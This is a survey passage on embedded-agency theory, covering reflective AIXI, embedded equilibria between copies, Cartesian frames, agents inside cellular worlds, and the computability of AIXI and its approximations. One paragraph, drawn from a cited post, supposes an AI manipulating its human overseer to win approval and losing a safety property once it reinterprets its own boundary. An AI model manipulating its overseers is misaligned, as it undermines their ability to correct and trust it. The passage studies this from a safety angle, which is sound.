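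The islands show how that can happen. Suppose the agent is 99 percent confident that it is the kind of agent that stays ashore. On that hypothesis, jumping has probability zero, so the agent can evaluate jumping using only the remaining 1 percent. If that 1 percent consists mostly of versions of itself that jump in and sink, jumping looks bad and the agent stays ashore. Its confidence was justified, yet it made the worse choice. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but he thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might repair it.

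### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues give the most complete account so far of an agent that includes itself in its hypotheses. Their basic object is a *universe*, a probability distribution over everything one agent does and perceives. It covers the agent's policy, including how the agent learns, as well as the environment and any other agents in it.

The agent has a weighted mixture ρ of universes, which it updates on its own actions as well as its percepts. The mixture gives it a *self-model* ρ(a | history), which predicts its next action, and an *environment model* ρ(e | history, a), which predicts the next percept given that action. The agent ignores the self-model when choosing a policy and picks the one with the highest expected reward under the environment model. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy an *embedded best response*. They also study agents that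 plan a limited number of steps ahead and use the self-model to predict their actions after that, as Self-AIXI does.

The environment model must be defined for every action, including those the agent will almost certainly not take, so the mixture must give every finite history positive probability. Including one completely random universe in the mixture is enough.

This is joint AIXI's rule for choosing actions, but the hypotheses can now include the agent. If the true universe is in the mixture, the agent's predictions converge to the truth about both itself and its surroundings. Two such agents can form accurate beliefs about each other, even though each one's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do. Unlike the true environment in the separate model, the true universe here depends on the agent's prior, because the prior influences the agent's policy, which is part of that universe.

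Meulemans and colleagues could have used a causal rule, under which the agent would update its beliefs about the universe only on percepts. They chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also think it is closer to current AI models, which learn to predict sequences of actions and observations and don't easily separate causes from correlations.

### When one's own action is evidence about others

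If two agents have the same designer, are copies of the same program, or have independently arrived at similar solutions to a problem, what one does is evidence about what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing.

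Suppose an agent assigns probability α to the other player being a copy of it, and otherwise expects an unrelated player who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent cooperates, the other player also cooperates with probability (1 + α)/2, so cooperating is worth 1 + α points. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability (1 − α)/2, so defecting is worth 2 − α points. Cooperating is better if α is above one half. With α = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. An agent that treated the other player's action as fixed, with a 50 percent chance of cooperation, would expect 1 point from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

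Neither player influences the other in any of these universes, but the agent believes that if it cooperates, it is probably in a universe whose players cooperate.

The players don't have to know in advance that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and start with a low α. Both follow the same deterministic rule, so they always make the same move, and each matching move is evidence that they are copies. The strength of that evidence depends on m, the probability that a policy drawn at random from the prior would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that always defected. The table uses α = 0.2 and illustrative values of m.

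| Joint defections so far | m | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both cooperate from the fourth round on. But m can't fall to zero, because some policies in the prior always defect. If m never falls below 0.1, agents that start with α below about 0.09 will defect forever. So one pair of identical agents can end up cooperating while another pair defects in the same game, because the two pairs have different priors.

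Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large α. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent can describe the agent once and use that description twice, so it is shorter than a program that has to describe two different agents. If each agent takes 100 bits to describe, this saves nearly 100 bits.

They measure the connection between a policy π and an environment ν, which here includes the other player, by

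S = log( w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) )

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the universe that combines them, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes that contain each one. In the one-round game with α = 0.6, the universe where both cooperate has weight 0.4, while each half has a total weight of 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, S is about 0.68 bits. For a universe where only one player cooperates, it is about −1.32 bits. The average over all four universes is about 0.28 bits. If S were zero for every universe, the agent would behave exactly like an agent in the separate model.

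In a universe with positive S, the guaranteed limit on total prediction error is exactly S lower for an agent that allows for a connection between the two halves than for one that treats them as unrelated. The actual errors need not differ, but the agent that allows for the connection never predicts worse on average over universes drawn from its own prior.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior the average connection is positive for every universal machine. This supports the idea that similar agents are evidence about each other, but it doesn't settle whether they will cooperate. The agents in the table cooperate only if α is above a definite threshold, and a positive average can be arbitrarily small. Whether they cooperate still depends on the choice of machine, which was also a serious problem for AIXI.

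### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing its policy assumes that the others will keep theirs. Copies can't reasonably assume this about each other, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also share one account of how their policies are related, which they use to evaluate actions that nobody takes.

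Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. Both players cooperate with certainty, so what would happen if one defected has to be defined as a limit. If the players cooperate together with probability 1 − ε and defect together with probability ε, then whenever one defects, the other does too, and this remains true in the limit as ε goes to zero. Each player therefore expects 1 point from defecting and 2 from cooperating, and so cooperates.

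This differs from the older idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which players receive related private signals, such as the lights at a crossroads. A driver who considers running a red light doesn't expect the other drivers to behave differently as a result.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that in infinitely repeated games with known rewards, their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided the agents' hypotheses include the truth. If all the agents also use the same mixture, they come arbitrarily close to an embedded equilibrium.

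The results are much weaker when agents have to learn the rewards too. *Any* set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because dogmatic beliefs like those in matching pennies can keep each agent from ever trying an alternative. So the definition alone hardly narrows down what agents will do, and any useful prediction has to come from their priors or from how they explore.

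An agent in the separate model can also learn to cooperate with its twin in this setting if it believes that the environment copies its actions, so that cooperating *causes* the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this belief is causally wrong, and they find it harder to justify giving it a high prior weight. But an instruction to repeat the last action is very short, so AIXI's own prior might favour this belief. Here the embedded agent may have a better explanation for what it sees without behaving any differently.

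### The reflective universal inductor

All this requires the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can ensure this for agents that predict their own actions, much as they did for reflective AIXI. But they dislike that the oracle arbitrarily distributes the missing probability of programs that never finish, which affects the agent's predictions for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

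As an alternative, Meulemans and colleagues propose the *reflective universal inductor*, a universal mixture over programs that can query the mixture itself. A program can query whether the mixture assigns a probability greater than p to a given next bit after a given history. The answers depend on the behavior of all the programs, which in turn depends on the answers. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists for every suitable prior, although there may be more than one.

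| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | The output of any program with the same oracle | The predictions of the universal mixture |
| Programs that never finish | The oracle shares out their missing probability | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per output bit | Unlimited | At most a number the program sets before asking |
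| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers a limited number of steps, which can grow |

Because of the limit on questions, an agent using the inductor can only approximate the best policy. If it plans further ahead and more accurately over time, it still approaches an equilibrium with other agents of the same kind. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two methods to future work.

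### Unlimited computing power

Every agent in this section has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A robot might redesign itself to think faster, but an agent that can already compute everything it needs would gain nothing by doing so.

Wyeth once hoped that AIXI's theory could also cover limited agents. He tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning engine, but concluded that AIXI has too much computing power for this to be interesting. It would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, so its theory can't explain how to use one well. He still thinks studying approximations of AIXI could lead to progress, but this depends on whether such ideals can guide weaker agents, which is disputed.

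Limit-computability narrows the gap only slightly, because nobody can tell when an approximation to a reflective oracle has become good enough to act on. Of the complications Demski and Garrabrant described, these agents deal best with a world that contains other agents like them, and they do much less to solve the problem of Emmy's small size.

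## The case that the boundary is a choice of description

Defenders and critics of the separate model disagree about whether a theory should start by placing the agent outside its world, but both usually take for granted what the agent is. Other researchers hold that "agent" and "environment" are labels an observer gives to two parts of one system, and that there can be more than one legitimate way to divide that system. On this view, the separate model is one possible description of a robot and is neither true nor false, so the useful question is what it leaves out.

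Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, already allows some choice about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *The definition of self*, usually draws it inside the body, so that a robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment, as do a person's muscles and skeleton.

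### One program with two guarantees

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary can matter even when it changes nothing about the machine. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. A theorist can count the shrinking as the agent's first step or as the environment's last. The program behaves identically either way, but the states it faces differ, and so do the values of its actions in those states.

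Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely screens and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 on one screen and 0 on the other. The learner can't tell the screens apart, and its only hypothesis is that the action is worth 0.5. If the screens are blurred together in the environment, there is one state, the hypothesis is correct, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If they are blurred together in the agent, there are two states, and the hypothesis is off by 0.5 in each. The guarantee then falls by twice the square root of the mean squared error, which is 2 × √0.25 = 1, to −0.5. The learner's actual average reward is 0.5 in both cases.

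Realizability therefore holds under only one of the two boundaries. Jiang fixes this by stating a theorem's assumptions only in terms of the learner's own estimates, averaged over data it could collect. Those averages are the same wherever the boundary is drawn, and the resulting guarantee is 0.5 under both descriptions.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant proposed a general language for such choices in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). A *Cartesian frame* over a set of possible worlds W has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of options. A matrix can represent it, with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Each of the agent's options can be a single action or a whole way of behaving over many years.

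In the simplest example, the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rain or sun.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

The agent can *ensure* a property of the world if some row has that property in every column. It can *prevent* the property if some row lacks it in every column, and it *controls* the property if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but it can't prevent this, because without the umbrella it gets wet only if it rains. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

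An agent can *observe* a property if its choices can depend on that property. More exactly, for any two rows, the frame must have a row that matches the first when the property holds and the second when it doesn't. The agent above can't observe rain, because no row means "take the umbrella only if it rains". Adding that row and its opposite, "take the umbrella only if it's sunny", gives a frame for an agent that sees the weather before it leaves home.

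The same four worlds allow other boundaries. A property is a set of worlds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, including one that always holds and one that never does. The table counts the properties each agent can ensure, control and observe. Its first two rows follow the lists in Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020).

| What counts as the agent | Rows × columns | Ensures | Controls | Observes |
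|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who can't see the weather | 2 × 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| A person who sees the weather | 4 × 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| The weather, with the person as its environment | 2 × 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| A bystander with no choices | 1 × 4 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| The person and the weather together | 4 × 1 | 15 | 14 | 2 |

A powerless bystander observes everything in Garrabrant's framework, because with only one option it trivially follows every conditional policy. Garrabrant accepts this result, which may seem odd, because the closest thing to an input in his framework is something that choices can depend on.

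He also proves that no agent controls a property it observes, provided the environment has at least one option. Suppose the person could observe whether they are carrying the umbrella. Then in some row they would have to leave it at home whenever they are carrying it and take it whenever they aren't, which is impossible in any world.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, define operations that move the boundary. *Externalizing* moves some of the agent's choices into the environment, and *internalizing* does the reverse. Suppose two housemates share the umbrella and both know the weather. Ana decides whether it goes out on rainy days, and Ben decides on sunny days. Together they are the agent in the second row of the table. If we externalize Ben's choices, Ana's environment has three distinct columns: rain, sun with the umbrella out, and sun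 with the umbrella at home. Ana can still ensure that nobody gets wet, but she no longer controls anything, because both her options lead to the same world whenever the sun shines.

Frames can include worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now includes the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing, although it can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor.

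### Is agency itself relative?

Cartesian frames assume that something is choosing. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference. They begin with a widely used definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a further choice.

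The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The source of an action depends on which variables a causal model includes, since a system may count as an agent under one choice of variables but not under another.

Almost anything can be described as having a goal. A rock's goal might be to roll downhill, and the goal of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might be to keep it there. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, so they need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful. Adaptation is similarly ambiguous, because a fixed rule adapts in the sense that it gives different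 outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or prove their main claim, and they leave open how to select a good frame. Their examples show that a judgement about agency needs such choices, but not that all choices are equally good. For example, a causal model of a collapsing wall that omits the wrecking ball is a poor model by ordinary standards.

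Physics also has equations that convert measurements from one frame of reference to another. Abel and colleagues give no equivalent. Cartesian frames have a partial one, called a *morphism*. It maps each option of one agent to an option of a second agent, and each option of the second agent's environment back to an option of the first agent's environment, so that corresponding pairs of options produce the same world. If there is a morphism from one frame to another, the second agent is at least as powerful as the first. For example, there is a morphism from the frame of the person who can't see the weather to the frame of the person who can.

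### Boundaries that move

Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains understanding and control of its environment. A learner driver, for example, chooses how far to turn the wheel and then watches where the car goes. An experienced driver just chooses to turn left, so the car's path has become something the driver controls rather than reacts to.

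Other agents can also make the boundary move. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers a game with fixed rules in which several agents learn. One agent can treat the others as part of its environment without changing its experience or rewards, provided they keep their policies fixed during an episode. But the others learn between episodes, so that agent's environment keeps changing even though the rules of the game stay the same.

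Malenfant calculates how long a useful pattern, such as finding a key before going to a door, will survive these changes. Suppose the pattern appears in 95 percent of an agent's successful episodes, half of all its episodes succeed, and each episode has at most 10 steps that depend on a partner. Each update to the partner shifts its action probabilities by at most 0.001. This changes the distribution of episodes by at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, and the pattern's share of the successes by at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. After five updates, the pattern will still appear in at least 85 percent of successes. If each update is half as large, the same bound holds for ten updates.

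### An automaton inside a universal computer

In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an *embedded* agent can be redescribed as a separate one under certain conditions, which the discussion so far has not shown. Their motivation is the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final policy. They derive the limits on the agent's memory or computing power from its place in the world, whereas earlier work imposed them by hand.

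Their world is an infinite collection of cells, each holding one of a finite number of symbols. At any time, only finitely many cells are non-blank. The same local rule determines every cell's next symbol from a finite neighbourhood, and the world can simulate any algorithm. In Conway's Game of Life, which is an example, a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its 8 neighbours, and its state two steps ahead depends on the 5 × 5 square centred on it.

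The agent is an *automaton* made of internal cells, which serve as its memory, input cells and output cells. The main assumption is that for some number of steps k, the contents of the internal cells k steps from now depend only on what the internal and input cells contain now. The contents of the output cells are also a function of the memory and the input, so the agent is a policy with a memory.

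The other side of the interaction is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model in which the environment's state and the agent's action determine what happens next, but the agent sees only part of the state. Here a state is a configuration of the whole world, an observation is the contents of the input cells, and an action is the contents of the output cells. There are infinitely many configurations, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on because each has only finitely many non-blank cells.

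The agent's capacity is bounded because its size is finite. If it has 20 internal cells with two possible symbols each, its memory has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. With constant input, it must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat forever. The world as a whole has no such limit. Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further constraints. An automaton can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't sense the finest details of its world, and each of its steps may take many steps of the world, so it can miss fast events.

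### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal that would make such an agent keep learning. An agent's *interactivity* is

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "past" and "future" are records of the agent's inputs and outputs, with the future covering a fixed number of steps. K(future) is the length of the shortest program that prints the future, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given the past. Suppose the future is 1,000 bits long. If the bits are all zeros, both programs are short, so interactivity is close to zero. If they are coin tosses unrelated to the past, both programs are about 1,000 bits long, and the difference is again close to zero. Interactivity is high only if the future is complicated but the past makes it predictable.

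Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest interactivity an agent with capacity C can reach is between αC and C, up to an additive constant, where α is a fraction less than 1. An agent can therefore always make use of more capacity. They argue for the lower limit by describing an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search possible futures.

Their argument for the upper limit assumes that the agent generates the whole record, including its inputs. This is true of an agent that observes only its own actions, but not of agents in general. If a neighbouring machine kept replaying a random string much longer than the agent's own description, the agent's future would be both complicated and predictable, and its interactivity could far exceed C. High interactivity also doesn't always mean that an agent is adapting, since it could score well by repeatedly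 reciting a stored random string. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative.

### The experiments

No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments use prediction error instead. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future behaviour. Interactivity is the total squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus that of a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's squared errors over three steps are 4, 5 and 6, and the learning copy's are 4, 2 and 1, interactivity is 15 − 7 = 8. Interactivity falls to zero if the predictor stops learning. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict it, and further learning then no longer reduces the error.

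The test has no outside environment. At each step, the agent's only input is its last action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network turns this list into the next action. The agent simulates 10 actions ahead, measures the errors of the two copies, and adjusts the network once to increase the difference between those errors. It then acts and updates its real predictor, which is linear.

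Lewandowski and colleagues compared purely linear networks with networks that used ReLU units, which make a network nonlinear. Both kinds were up to four layers deep. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity with actions that resembled a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow for a short time but had to keep relearning. Adding layers to the linear network increased its interactivity a lot, while widening them helped only slightly. A deep linear network can't represent more functions than a single sufficiently wide linear layer, so the extra layers probably helped by letting the network change faster.

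Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that unstable training could explain some of the ReLU network's failure, because looking 10 actions ahead through four layers is like training a network 40 layers deep. The experiments test which learning methods can keep adapting. They don't place an agent inside a universal computer, so the case for redescribing embedded agents depends on the proof.

### What the separate description loses

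In the usual model, which separates the agent from its environment, the environment responds only to the agent's actions. In Lewandowski and colleagues' decision process, the environment's state includes the agent's internal cells. Their main assumption limits what can affect these cells but doesn't restrict the cells' own effects. In the Game of Life, an internal cell at the edge of the agent directly influences the cells next to it, whether or not they are output cells. The world can therefore respond to the agent's calculations, as in Soares's example of an agent that loses a prize because its computations generate too much heat. Lewandowski and colleagues' process allows for this only by including the agent twice, once as the policy and once as part of the environment's state.

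It also becomes unclear what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take. A decision process has to specify a next state for every action, but a configuration of the whole world already determines the agent's output. One could overwrite the output cells and run the world from there, but then the agent's output would conflict with its own program, while any copies of the agent elsewhere would carry on as before.

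The choice of boundary can change which action is better, as the example of the two robots with buttons shows. Pressing the button takes 1 point from the robot that presses it and gives the other robot 2. One Cartesian frame has a row for each of the first robot's actions and a column for each of the other's, and not pressing is better in both columns. Another frame has a row for each output of their shared program and only one column, and pressing is better. Both are legitimate frames over the same worlds, and the theory doesn't specify which one the robot should use.

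Damage to the agent fits the separate description, but awkwardly. The input cells must include everything nearby that could affect the inside within k steps. If a glider crashes into the agent, the glider's approach counts as an observation and the wreckage counts as updated memory. The proof still holds, but the "update rule" is whatever physics does to the agent's cells, which may have little to do with the program a designer put there. The definition also ties the agent to a fixed set of cells, so it doesn't cover an agent that moves.

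Goals can depend on the boundary too. The post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an agent separate from its environment using four kinds of thing (states of the environment, observations, internal states and actions) and four maps between them, for observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. An agent's goal can concern any of these. A person who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality seems to care about the environment, while one who enters gladly may care only about observations. An agent's behaviour often doesn't show which of these its goal concerns. A thermostat might be trying to control the temperature of a room, the reading on its sensor or its own internal state.

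The post also considers agents whose goals concern their own decision map, such as an agent that tries to implement whichever decision procedure its human overseer approves of most. The post argues that this agent would have less reason to manipulate the overseer than one that tries to maximize approval of each action. But it warns that such boundaries are "part of the map, not the territory", and that an agent might discover this. The post predicts that an AI would remain capable after this discovery, just as people went on acting after they learned that they were made of atoms. However, if the AI came to see itself as the whole universe, a goal about its own decisions would become a goal about the state of the world, and the safety benefit would be lost.

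### Which part has to run?

In the separate model, the agent has to run, while the environment only has to be described. If the boundary is a free choice, it may seem that this requirement can move with it. Dai's sealed box, which answers questions about whether programs halt, provides a test. If the boundary surrounds only a person who owns a working box, the agent may be computable, and its environment is strange. If the boundary also includes the box, the agent can do things that no program can do. Moving the boundary changes whether "the agent" is computable without changing the person or the box.

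Cartesian frames can't determine which part has to be runnable, because they leave out how much computation a choice requires. "Carry an umbrella on day n only if the nth computer program eventually halts" is a valid row, although no machine could follow it for every n. In Lewandowski and colleagues' world, by contrast, the same rule governs everything, so both the agent and the rest of the world have to be runnable wherever one draws the boundary between them.

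Moving the boundary doesn't remove any work. Suppose a game program has 50 milliseconds to choose a move and needs 10 to shrink the image and 30 to decide. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the agent has 50 milliseconds for 40 milliseconds of work. If it belongs to the environment, the image arrives 10 milliseconds later, and the agent has 40 milliseconds for 30 milliseconds of work, which leaves the same 10 milliseconds to spare.

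The requirement that a decision procedure be runnable therefore comes from the need to build it. Russell and Subramanian's designer has to write a program for a given machine, so the line between the program and everything else isn't arbitrary for that purpose. A theorist who only scores agents can draw the line wherever it is convenient. This answer works less well for an agent that can rewrite itself, because the program it writes may replace the program that wrote it.

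## Must a standard of rational choice be one that an agent can run?

A designer has to produce a program, but someone who only wants to judge programs could use a standard that no program can meet, such as AIXI. Researchers disagree about whether AIXI can still guide the design of real agents. They mostly agree on the mathematics, which starts with a short proof that no runnable agent does well in every environment.

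### An environment built to defeat the agent

For any deterministic program that chooses between actions 0 and 1, one can write an environment that contains a copy of the program. At each step, the environment runs the copy on the history so far and gives the real agent 1 point for doing the opposite of what the copy chose. An agent that runs the program always makes the same choice as the copy, so it never scores. An agent that runs the same program but reverses its choices scores a point at every step. This is a diagonal argument, as is Turing's proof about the halting problem.

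The environment can be easy for other agents. In a version by Leike and Hutter, the agent gets no reward until it first departs from the program's choices, and 1 point per step from then on. If the program starts with action 0, an agent that always outputs 1 collects the full reward.

Randomizing its actions helps the agent only a little. In the first version, the environment can compute the probability of each action and reward the less likely one, which limits the agent to about half a point per step.

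The environment's program consists of the agent's program plus a fixed amount of code that runs it and reverses the result. If that code takes 200 bits, an agent with a million-bit program fails in an environment whose program is 1,000,200 bits long. Improving the agent doesn't remove the problem, because the improved agent has a diagonal environment of its own.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that for every program that predicts sequences of bits, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The shortest program for that sequence is at most a constant longer than the predictor. So a predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence it always gets wrong would be one of those it was supposed to learn.

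Predictors of about the minimum length exist. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant are enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits until that many have produced enough output, then follows one that matches the observations. But no general method can calculate the stored number. Legg also proves that once n exceeds a certain size, probably around 1,000, a consistent system of mathematics can't prove that any particular program is such a predictor. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor and print it, so the predictor would have a description shorter than the minimum.

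Legg concludes that developing very general predictors, or agents that learn from rewards, must at some point become mainly experimental. But the result concerns predictors that handle *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A trivial program that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. The sequences that require complex predictors also take an extremely long time to compute. One short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, but after 20 observations it runs about two million programs for about two million steps each, or roughly four trillion steps in total.

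### A reasoner too slow for its own world

Soares uses a similar comparison of running times to show why a time limit doesn't make Solomonoff's method suitable for an embedded agent. Suppose the method considers only programs shorter than 20 bits that take at most 1,000 steps per turn. There are about a million of these, so running them all can take a billion steps per turn. A world that contains this computation must take at least as many steps, so it isn't among the candidates, and the method gives its own existence a probability of zero. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because the method could then take 10¹⁵ steps per turn.

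The harm from this exclusion depends on what the agent has to predict. A robot's world includes its own processor, but a fast program may still predict the path of a ball across the robot's camera image. The exclusion matters most when percepts depend on the agent's own calculations, as when the agent meets a copy of itself. No candidate has enough time to simulate the copy step by step, although a shortcut might predict what it does.

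### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter use the diagonal environment to prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine supplies its prior. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. The environment that rewards only departures from that program would then be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight, say one in a million. In that environment, AIXI gets no reward while it follows the program. It learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero. But this environment still fits all the evidence and gives full reward for departing, so AIXI must value departing at one millionth of full reward or more. Once the reward it expects from continuing falls below that, AIXI departs from the program, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

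This is consistent with the earlier result that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, which is an average calculated before the agent starts. For some universal machines, no program can meet the stricter requirement of staying within some small margin ε of the best value after *every* possible history.

A function is limit-computable if a program with a halting oracle could compute it. Functions at the next level require a halting oracle for programs that themselves use a halting oracle, and so on. The table gives the highest level that each version of AIXI can require.

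| | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment with computable probabilities | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | One level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | Two levels above | One level above |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | One level above | Limit-computable |

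Exact choice is harder because two actions may have the same value. Either would do, but no program can always detect the tie. The original definition adds another difficulty by counting rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives 1 point and the environment then stops, while another gives 0.01 points and the environment then continues forever without giving any more. The original AIXI takes the second action. Leike and Hutter's revision counts every reward received, so it prefers the first.

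They propose that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit-computable, because an ordinary program can't even approximate anything at a higher level. Leike later showed that a version of BayesExp, an agent that explores more than AIXI, is also limit-computable.

### Two versions that run

Hutter wanted an agent that uses at most t steps of computation per action and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same limit. He suspected that no such agent exists, so he designed one, AIXItl, that takes longer by a constant factor. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length for programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate their expected reward. Before each action, it runs all of these programs for up to t steps each. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs,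 a program that greatly overestimated its reward could determine every action.

AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This requires about t · 2ˡ steps per action. Even if l is only 100, AIXItl may have to run up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs before each move. The initial proof search usually takes much longer still. Hutter also points out that a program might act well but be unable to justify its choices quickly, or might need to carry out its own strategy from the beginning, as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game halfway through.

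In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built a much more practical agent by replacing both halves of AIXI's equation. Their agent considers all rules of a certain form, rather than all programs. These rules predict the next bit from up to 96 recent bits, and simpler rules get more weight. An existing algorithm calculates this mixture exactly and quickly. To plan, the agent simulates a few hundred to 25,000 possible futures before each move, concentrating on the promising ones. It looks 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the task.

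It did at least as well as two competing learning methods on eight small problems. The table shows what it needed to get close to the best possible performance on four of them, using a workstation of the time.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in a four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Listen for a tiger, then choose a door | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
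| Noughts and crosses against random play | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The same agent learned to play a version of Pacman with 10⁶⁰ possible states, seeing only its immediate surroundings. It avoided walls, looked for food and ran from ghosts, but it hadn't learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

These results came more from the prediction method than from AIXI's long-range planning. When Veness and colleagues substituted a much simpler planner, performance hardly changed on six of the eight problems. It fell a lot only on a harder version of the tiger problem, from 3.97 points per step to −0.97. They attributed the planner's small effect on most problems to their modest choice of tasks. The agent also had to take random actions at first, because working out when exploration is worthwhile, as AIXI does, would have taken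 too much computing. They did not expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### Can an ideal guide the agents it judges?

In a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, nostalgebraist expects theories of this type to become useless. The objection starts with a set S of strategies that real agents could carry out. An ideal like AIXI amounts to a rule R, under which the agent compares all the strategies in S using the evidence and follows whichever does best. R performs very well, but it is usually not in S. For example, AIXI considers computable hypotheses but is not computable.

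Any agent that someone builds is one member of S. A computable program can average several models and favour the simpler ones, if that is a good idea, but that program is also on the ideal's list. The ideal adds only the benefit of averaging over the whole list, which no real agent can get. Nostalgebraist concludes that R can't explain why one practical program reasons better than another. A chess champion may make the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, without following even a rough version of that procedure.

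One commenter replied with a different chess example. Searching every line of play to the end would be perfect but far too slow, whereas searching a few moves ahead and estimating the resulting position works quite well. Nostalgebraist answered that there are many ways to truncate an ideal, and the ideal doesn't determine which will work. For example, many infinite series add up to π. The first ten terms of one give 3.04, while the first ten of another give 3.14159. Both are truncations of π, so being a truncation can't explain why the second is more accurate.

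AIXItl and the Monte Carlo agent are both cut-down versions of AIXI. AIXItl would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, while the Monte Carlo agent learns simple poker. The difference comes from the algorithms their designers added.

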